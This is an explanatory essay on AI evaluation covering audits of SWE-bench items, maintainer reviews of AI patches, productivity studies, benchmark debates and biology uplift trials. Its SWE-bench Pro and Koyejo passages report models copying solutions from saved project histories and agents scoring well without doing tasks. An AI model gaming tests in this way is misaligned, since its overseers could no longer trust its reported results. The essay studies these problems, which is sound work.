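The tests for each bug come from the original pull request, so they fit the original programmer's solution. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst mismatches. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. These became SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of coding ability. Its scope is narrow. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

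SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has longer and harder tasks. Its public set contains 731 of them in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.)

### Reading the failed items

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the items caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 items (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

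In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One item's task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that uses another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. The original pull request for one mathematics item fixed three issues, but the model is given the description of only one and is tested on all three.

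The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty items among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all 500 in Verified. OpenAI chose items that a strong model, o3, had trouble with, which is where tests that reject correct code should turn up. The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. o3's success on those items shows that their tests can be passed, but not that the tests are strict enough. An audit of failures will mostly miss tests that accept bad code.

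Brand and Denain had made a lower estimate in 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 items that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated that between 5% and 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. Because they sampled harder items than OpenAI did, they should have found at least as high a rate of faults, but their rate was lower, at 35%. OpenAI's reviewers probably caught problems that the pair missed, or expected less guesswork from a programmer, although Brand and Denain thought they were being very strict. Auditors have to judge how much a programmer should infer from a vague bug report, even when the audit is factual.

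Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed", but its *SWE-bench Verified* gives no reason for the label and still cites the 5–10% estimate, so the rating doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI also searched for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each item for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some items. Gemini reproduced the corrected line of code when given only an item's identification number.

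Memory can also make an unfair item solvable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's private reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". That goes somewhat further than its published evidence, which included examples of exposure but no estimate of how many points exposure added. Still, it makes sense to stop reporting the scores when the best ones differ by a few points and memory could account for the difference.

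### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In July 2026 it audited Pro too, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks.

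| Audit | Items reviewed | How the reviewers chose them | Judged faulty | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Brand and Denain | 40 | Unsolved by five leading systems | 14 | 5–10% (extrapolated) |
| Verified, OpenAI | 138 | Not solved consistently by o3 | 82 | 16.4% |
| Pro, OpenAI's agents and researcher | 286 | Flagged by filter | 200 | 27.4% |
| Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 286 | Flagged by filter | 249 | 34.1% |

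OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all Pro tasks are faulty, which appears to be nearly twice the share in Verified, because the 59.4% figure for Verified covers only part of that benchmark. The comparison is rough, since the filter could flag tasks that models passed as well as ones they failed. Neither review examined the 445 unflagged tasks, so any faults the filter missed would raise the total.

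Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of Pro is broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. A model may also pass by guessing or remembering a requirement that the task leaves out. The share of broken tasks therefore doesn't show whether a model's score is too high or too low.

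OpenAI ran both reviews itself, though the engineers had to form a view of each task before consulting the automated analysis. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, provides some outside support. It had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Testers can prevent this different fault by deleting the later history, as Epoch AI does before it runs Verified.

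### Whether a maintainer would take the patch

Even a perfect set of tests would check only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether they can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it will cause trouble later.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches that had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without being told who or what had written each patch, and decided whether to merge it or request changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for picky or inconsistent reviewing.

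After that adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the tests did. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Using maintainers' decisions instead of the tests cut METR's time horizon for Sonnet 4.5 from about 50 minutes to about eight. The maintainers often objected to style or to a disregard for the project's standards, but they also found patches that broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

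METR told the maintainers not to mind if a patch came without new tests, which helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit might suggest. But the sample is small and not random, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be a bad patch. Maintainers also ask for more than the engineers in OpenAI's audit, who were checking whether a working solution could pass the tests.

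An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gives a better idea of how much work remains after the tests pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours. These are rough guesses about four patches, but they suggest that passing the tests left about a third of the work to do.

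### Slower with AI, then probably faster

Those tasks came from projects in a trial of whether AI saves programmers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each of the developers' 246 tasks. When it was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

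The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). METR (2025), which ran the trial, thought the developers' misjudgement was a much more robust lesson than the slowdown. That seems right, since the slowdown estimate was imprecise and came from one unusual group, experts on large projects they knew well.

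In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR doesn't trust either number because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from joining.

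All of this excludes the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. METR also had trouble measuring time when developers ran several agents at once or did something else while waiting. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about developers now, and the update only roughly indicates how much faster they have become.

### More code and more reviewing

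Studies that use company records don't have to persuade people to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed.

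Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests each reviewer handled roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers reversed or repaired merged changes at about the same rate as before, which is some reassurance about quality, but those rates include only faults that somebody noticed.

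Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues regard the gains at this company, which set no limits on AI use, as closer to an upper bound than to an average. The gains were mostly in newer code, with very little in old code, which fits the slowdown METR had found on mature projects.

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Some of the added code may also be worth less than the time a person would have needed to write it. Epoch AI points out that people would never have written some of it without AI because it would have taken too long, so counting those hours overstates the gain.

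### One developer's hour

A high score, a slower developer and more code are compatible because they measure different parts of the work. Suppose a repair takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends 25 minutes writing instructions, waiting and reading the result. The patch passes the tests 60% of the time and then needs 26 minutes of tidying, as in METR's estimate. Otherwise she starts again by hand. Her average time is

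25 + 0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 60 ≈ 65 minutes

She is 8% slower with a model that scores 60% than she is without one. A moderately better model, which passes 80% of the time and leaves ten minutes of tidying, would cut her average to 45 minutes, 25% less than she takes without a model. If 15 of those minutes are waiting, and she spends them on another task, each repair takes only 30 minutes of her attention. She can then produce twice as many repairs as she could without a model, which doubles the number her colleagues have to review.

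All the numbers except the 26 minutes are invented, but the arithmetic shows why nobody can infer a productivity gain from a benchmark score. The gain depends on what happens after the tests and on how long the job would have taken without the model.

### What the job includes

Someone who says that models "can do software engineering" might mean that they pass hidden tests, write patches that maintainers accept, save developers time or help companies ship more. Some narrower claims are easy to accept whichever meaning is intended. Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium bugs in Python projects without help. Later findings on contamination weaken that inference, but it could be tested with new problems.

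Maintainers' approval looks like a better criterion than passing tests for the broader claim that AI writes usable code, because projects merge good patches. It isn't a fixed standard, though, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted. METR also notes that standards may change as agents write and review more code. It considers it possible, though somewhat unlikely, that documentation and tidy formatting will matter less for AI systems, which remember more and type faster than people. For now, a project that expects to maintain code for ten years needs code that does more than pass tests, though passing can reasonably be enough for a script needed for one afternoon.

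The dispute over SWE-bench's items was factual, and inspecting them quickly changed minds. As a result, OpenAI abandoned one version of the benchmark and then withdrew its support for the next, though the exact share of faulty items remains uncertain. People also disagree about what counts as being able to do software engineering, partly because they want the code for different purposes. The maintainers' reviews and productivity studies have made those differences easier to see but haven't resolved them.

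## Public benchmarks: tracking research and deciding what to deploy

Reviewers can find faulty items in SWE-bench by reading them, but some critics would object to public benchmarks even if every item were sound. They call benchmarks "broken" because the scores are a poor guide to how a system will perform in a hospital or a law firm. Machine-learning researchers reply that benchmarks have driven progress in their field for decades. Both sides mostly accept the same scores. One explanation for the dispute is that researchers want to measure progress, while the critics want to know whether a system is ready to use. This explains much of the disagreement, but some of the critics' objections apply to research as well.

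### Grover's museum

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is a standard statement of the critics' position. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things you find on a wall, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

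Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of general ability resemble this museum. One of their examples is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs used to test whether programs can recognise objects. One of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Another example is GLUE, a set of language tasks that its makers presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. The critics think researchers built such benchmarks largely from whatever material was easy to get, without a theory of vision or language to guide the choice. A higher score shows that a program has improved on those items, but not that it is closer to understanding images or language in general.

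They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and their own history of benchmarking includes many of the arguments for it. In the 1980s IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted an arrangement later called the Common Task Framework. Competitors received the same public training data, worked on the same task and submitted their programs to a referee for scoring. Researchers who had once seen new results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Major breakthroughs were still rare, but people could recognise small improvements and build on them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits ImageNet with starting the deep-learning boom, after an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals in 2012.

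The first common tasks were narrow, practical jobs, such as turning speech into text. People wanted machines to do exactly those jobs, so they could check a test by comparing it with the job itself. Raji and colleagues object to using the same method for "understanding", which nobody has defined well enough for such a comparison.

### Nineteen interviews

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 to find out how people use benchmark scores. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The researchers included doctoral students and professors, and the product group included engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

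All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, and they gave more weight to bad results than to good ones. If a score fell, developers looked for a mistake. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But a good score was rarely enough to get a product released.

The groups differed over what a higher benchmark score proved. The researchers considered beating the previous best score a success in itself. One doctoral student said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher", and the leader of an AI team said that journals and conferences wouldn't publish a paper that failed to beat the benchmark. A software developer in the product group had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. A colleague got nervous when people proposed doing so, since nobody could know how customers would use the model. A policy researcher said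 that governments need to know what AI systems can do in absolute terms and can't learn that from a ranking.

An AI engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which all the models score between 70% and 80%. A law firm has to decide whether 80% is good enough or whether to wait for 95% or 99%. If people score 60% on the same questions, 80% may be very good, but the firm can't tell that from the models' scores alone.

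The interviews are better evidence of how these people reason than of how common each view is. The three people interviewed from policy can't represent everyone who works in the field. Hardy and colleagues found participants partly through their own contacts and referrals from other participants, and few of the 19 had decided against using benchmarks. The study also relied on participants' accounts of their own decisions.

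One exception supports the critics' point about narrow tasks. A participant who builds speech-recognition systems was satisfied with the public benchmarks, which count how many words a system gets wrong. Users care about nearly the same thing, so the score researchers use also helps people choose a product.

### Six activities called evaluation

Benchmarks are only one kind of evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six groups by their goals, methods and research cultures.

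| Paradigm | What the evaluators usually want to know | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system does better under the same conditions | ImageNet | 57% |
| Evals | Whether a system can cause harm | Red-teaming language models | 10% |
| Construct-oriented | How much of an underlying ability a system has | Inferring mathematical ability from test answers | 12% |
| Exploratory | Whether a hypothesis about a system's behaviour is right | Checking whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A" | 14% |
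| Real-world impact | What changes when people use a system | Studying how helpful people find models for mathematics | 3% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Whether a system stays within stated limits | Checking self-driving cars | 8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers belong to two groups. The shares are only a rough guide to the field because Burden and colleagues deliberately chose a varied set of papers.

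The survey also describes how different groups use the term "capability evaluation" for tests with different purposes. Developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses that adopt AI want to know whether it can automate particular tasks. If a regulator and a hospital both asked for a capability evaluation of the same model, the regulator might want to know the worst thing a determined user could do with it, and the hospital might want to know how often it makes mistakes in discharge letters. Each could accept the other's results as accurate and still find them useless for its own decision. The European Union's AI Act is similarly ambiguous, using "evaluation" both for measuring a model's capabilities and for identifying its risks.

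This example groups developers with regulators, whereas Hardy and colleagues' interviews showed a divide between researchers and people in product and policy. The groupings differ because developers use evaluations for more than one purpose, so a person's job is only a rough guide to what they want from a score. A team may compare versions of a model on a benchmark every day during training, then need quite different evidence before releasing it.

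### Compass and certificate

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that the dispute persists because researchers and critics have different uses of benchmarks in mind. Researchers use a benchmark as a compass, to tell whether a change to a model is an improvement. Critics object to using it as a certificate that a system is ready to deploy.

Koyejo takes this distinction from Michael Scriven, who separated formative from summative evaluation in 1967. A teacher who comments on a draft so that the student can improve it is doing formative evaluation, while an examiner who decides whether a student may practise medicine is doing summative evaluation. Scores that are all ten points too high do little harm in formative evaluation, as long as better versions still score higher. In summative evaluation, the same error could let an unready system pass.

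Koyejo separates two questions that people often confuse: who acts on a score, and whether they read it as a direction or a level. The builder usually wants a direction and an outsider usually wants a level, but a development team may also set an internal pass mark. Problems arise when people apply a score produced for one use to another without new evidence, as when a buyer assumes that the top-ranked model must be good enough.

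Mistakes in the two uses also harm different people. A team that misreads a benchmark during development wastes a training run, while wrongly certifying a system often harms users who had no part in the decision. A company can reduce this risk by running a pilot. A regulator setting a safety threshold has fewer chances to experiment, and developers will optimise their models to meet the threshold.

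Koyejo cites the 19 interviews as evidence that people's positions in the disagreement depend on their purposes. He helped conduct that study, so the interviews and his essay are not independent evidence. His argument also depends on the factual claim that a benchmark's ranking can be right even when its scores are wrong, which the interviews can't establish.

### New photographs, nearly the same order

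His main evidence for that claim is a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another collection of images, and ran existing models on them. Every model did worse than on the original test sets. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order.

Four imaginary image classifiers show what this means for different users.

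| Classifier | Old test | New test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| B | 76% | 65% | 11 |
| C | 72% | 59% | 13 |
| D | 65% | 51% | 14 |

A researcher who wants to know whether A's design improves on B's would reach the same conclusion from either test. A company that requires 75% accuracy would have accepted A and B based on the old test but would reject all four based on the new one. If it had bought A expecting 20 mistakes per 100 pictures, it would now have to deal with 32.

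The ranking holds because the new test lowers every classifier's score by a similar amount. Two models can swap places only if the leader loses more points than its rival by a margin at least as large as its original lead. When all the losses lie between 11 and 14 points, that margin can't be more than three, so any two models more than three points apart on the old test keep their order. Models closer together can swap, and developers often announce new records with leads of less than three points.

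The result also bears on an old worry that years of competition on the same benchmark produce models that fit its quirks. If the leading models had ranked highest mainly because they fit quirks of the old photographs, their scores should have dropped the most on new ones, and the ranking should have changed. The ranking barely changed, so most of the improvements were probably real, at least for photographs of that kind.

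### When the order is wrong too

Koyejo treats this study as proof that a ranking can stay the same on new photographs, but not that rankings always will. Testing on new photographs checks for only one threat to a ranking, and he describes others that can change it.

Developers train some models more than others for the kind of task in a test. Koyejo reports that Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that this distorts comparisons between model families. Unlike contamination, it can happen without the models having been trained on the test questions themselves. It is similar to a student practising many multiple-choice papers before an exam.

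Suppose the four imaginary systems were language models taking two multiple-choice exams, with the same scores as in the table. C's developer then gives it extra practice with the format, which adds seven points to both scores. C now gets 79% on the old exam and 66% on the new one, beating B on both. Fresh questions don't expose the problem, because the practice helps just as much with them. The ranking is stable, but it misleads anyone who takes it to show which model knows more.

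Testers could give every model the same practice before the test. These equal conditions, like those the Standard harness sets for ARC-AGI-3, would suit a researcher better than a customer who plans to use the models as sold.

Saturation is another threat. Koyejo, citing a paper he co-wrote (Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), reports that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. When all the scores are near the top, the differences are small, so chance is more likely to affect the ranking. Suppose one model answers 97% of questions correctly in the long run and another answers 96%. On a 500-question exam, if their mistakes are independent, the weaker model will tie or win about one time in five. With long-run rates of 70% and 60%, that would happen less than once in a thousand exams.

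Faulty items also do more damage when scores are near the maximum. If ten of the 500 official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98% and ranks below a model that has memorised the official answers, which scores 100%. According to work that Koyejo cites, faulty tasks can change how AI agents rank, and some agents get high scores without doing the task at all.

Replacing a saturated benchmark is hard. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

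Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers who studied training for the test task, doesn't clearly belong to either camp. He has written a book about benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine, he believes that they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and he has studied both where they went wrong and why they drove progress anyway. His work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner suggests that a benchmark can support a comparison between models with similar preparation for its task, but that a difference between models with unequal preparation may reflect the preparation more than the models.

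### What different purposes leave unexplained

Koyejo cites Raji and colleagues as the standard example of critics who object to using benchmarks to certify models for deployment and conclude that benchmarks are broken. That isn't quite fair to them, because they mainly dispute the claim that higher scores on ImageNet or GLUE show progress towards general abilities, which is a claim about research rather than deployment.

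The stable ranking on new ImageNet photographs doesn't settle that question, because the new photographs came from the same kind of task. Raji and colleagues recall the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many people had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms on standard datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. The classifiers may have improved and kept their ranking on new flowers, but Wagstaff's point was that nobody had shown that botanists needed them.

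Interviewees also raised doubts that have little to do with purpose. A doctoral student who worked on medical benchmarks said that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how models performed in the clinic. The software developer who had never seen a benchmark determine a launch decision also complained that MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, contained questions that were wrong. Whether an answer key is wrong is a factual question that matters to both researchers and customers.

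Hardy and colleagues report that people in product and policy often found even their own organisations' benchmarks inadequate for important decisions. Building a test for the right purpose therefore doesn't seem to be enough. Some of those internal tests may have been poorly made, but Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations that their measured accuracy had created, although experts had supplied the correct answers for the tests. Koyejo writes that researchers mostly don't yet know how to build a certificate for systems that people can use in open-ended ways.

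Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) seem to offer broader evidence in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 papers to compare research in AI ethics, which often studies present harms such as discrimination, with research in AI safety, which often studies dangerous capabilities and loss of human control. They concluded that researchers in both fields question what evaluations can establish. If researchers with such different concerns share these doubts, differences in purpose can't be the only source of the dispute.

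The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears. The theme "Safety claims must earn evidential authority" appears in 53 of 71 ethics papers (74.65%) and 70 of 92 safety papers (76.09%). These 163 papers are a small part of the collection, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded from this analysis the roughly 95% that paid little attention to the other field. Researchers who engage with a neighbouring field may well be more critical of common methods than their colleagues are.

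An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read these papers and assigned the themes. The two researchers checked the earlier selection of the 163 papers but didn't compare the themes with an independent human judgement. A paper counts towards the theme if it received at least one of the theme's labels. The most common of these was "Safety-oriented AI evaluation and benchmarking", which the model could apply both to papers that recommend evaluation and to papers that doubt it. Across all the themes, 71% of the labels marked a paper as endorsing the risk or remedy in question. So the share of papers that distrust evaluations could be much lower than the roughly 75% that count towards the theme.

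The quoted examples don't match perfectly either, although both papers are about whether a measurement means what people think it means. According to one of the ethics papers, many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. The safety paper is about probes, which are tools for reading a model's internal states.

Even a carefully coded version of this study would be a limited test of the purposes explanation, because researchers in both fields often want to know whether a system is safe or fair enough to use. They may therefore share a summative purpose despite their other differences. A better test would compare them with people who build models and use benchmarks every day. The ethics paper's objection is still serious for that group, because researchers who can't say what a benchmark measures can't be sure that a higher score is progress.

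People argue about public benchmarks largely because some use them to guide research and others use them to decide what to deploy. They can resolve much of this disagreement by stating which decision a score is meant to support. But even people who all use benchmarks for research disagree about what counts as progress towards a general ability. Testing models on new photographs largely settled whether ImageNet's ranking would hold on a new test, but nobody has established how many other benchmarks' rankings hold when models have had unequal training or the benchmark is saturated.

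## Biological risk: how much evidence a safety decision needs

A company that releases a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon may not be able to undo the harm, whereas a hospital that picks the wrong model can usually replace it. The company therefore has to decide how much evidence of danger to wait for before it acts.

In 2025 the evidence seemed to conflict. Models scored higher than specialists on a written test of practical virology, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with access to models did no better than beginners with only the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards that year without proof that their models were dangerous. Whether they were right depends partly on the test results and partly on how much harm would come from adding unneeded safeguards or leaving out needed ones.

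### What a model adds

Uplift is how much a model improves people's success rate beyond what they could achieve with their other resources. If 10% of people can finish a job with a search engine and 15% can finish it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Without a comparison group, a model that repeats textbook information might look dangerous even though it adds nothing.

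Early uplift studies were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one such study among seven leading developers. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which tested planning but not laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger trial. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

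The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. With so few successes, two more in the model group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

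Most of the other results favoured the models. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

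### One interval, two headlines

That interval ranges from success being about a quarter less likely with models to more than two and a half times as likely. A reporter can correctly write that the trial found no significant effect, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and a biosecurity official can correctly reply that the trial doesn't exclude a doubling.

Models may still help despite a finding of "no significant effect." The interval comes from a Bayesian analysis, which assigns probabilities to the possible sizes of the effect. This analysis gives an 85.5% chance that models help at least a little on a typical task. If the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the published figures suggest, there is about a 13% chance that models at least double the success rate.

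The upper limit is also good reason for anyone who feared that models were making beginners five times as successful in 2025 to worry less. But the evidence doesn't settle the question for someone who would act on a doubling.

### Better than virologists, less help than YouTube

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, consists of expert-written questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. In a METR (2026) post, a researcher who helped run the trial reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the questions that don't need images.

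These results are compatible with the trial because the two support different claims. The virology test shows how well a model answers once an expert has described the problem in technical language. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand.

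The standard of comparison also differs. The virology test compares a model with specialists, whereas the trial compares people who have a model with people who have the internet. A model could know more than most virologists and still help a beginner little more than a good video would. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models' own mistakes partly explained the trial's result, which some people took as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. The team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, studied a task that begins with choices a person can make at a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with the right choices, but their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination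 that could have worked. Twelve of the group succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12/29) instead of 21% (12/56).

The higher figure is an upper bound, since people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. But the distinction between bad advice and clumsiness matters for forecasts, because better models can remove bad advice much more easily. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

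### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought people should be more confident that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

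Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours risked a false alarm, while excluding them risked missing a danger.

Hong and colleagues faced a similar choice about 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Their main analysis counts these people as failures, and the model group's resulting lead in growing cells, 69% to 55%, isn't statistically significant. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the lead was 80% to 63%, which is significant. Counting everyone preserves the random assignment, but a safety team might reasonably care more about people who persist, as long as it chooses the count before seeing which one looks worse.

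In a traditional reply to Rudner, Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave decisions to others. That is roughly what happened here, since the trial team published an interval and the companies made the decisions. This leaves the problem with the companies, which still need to know what probability is high enough to act on.

### When precaution pays

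Suppose safeguards impose a burden C, which includes both the company's expenses and the trouble for biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses. Without safeguards, the release has a probability p of leading to a loss L. For simplicity, suppose the safeguards would prevent that loss completely.

Without safeguards, the expected loss is p × L. With them, the cost is C whatever happens. Safeguards are therefore cheaper on average when

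p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

If the safeguards cost 1 and the loss would be 100, precaution pays whenever the probability of harm is above 1%.

| Probability of harm | Expected loss without safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | No safeguards |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | Safeguards |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | Safeguards |

Real safeguards are imperfect, so L should include only the loss they would prevent. If they would prevent only half of the total loss, the threshold rises to 2%.

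That 1% and the 5% in a scientist's usual significance test measure different things. To run the test, researchers assume that models make no difference and calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to models as the one they observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, they call the result significant. This limits false alarms to about one in 20 when there is no effect, but it doesn't limit how often researchers miss a real one.

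That is a sensible policy for a journal, since a false discovery can mislead a whole field and someone can usually find a missed one later. But in the example, a missed danger does about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Someone who misread the 5% convention as a requirement to be 95% sure of harm before acting would leave the safeguards off even if the probability of harm were 50%, accepting an expected loss of 50 to avoid a loss of 1.

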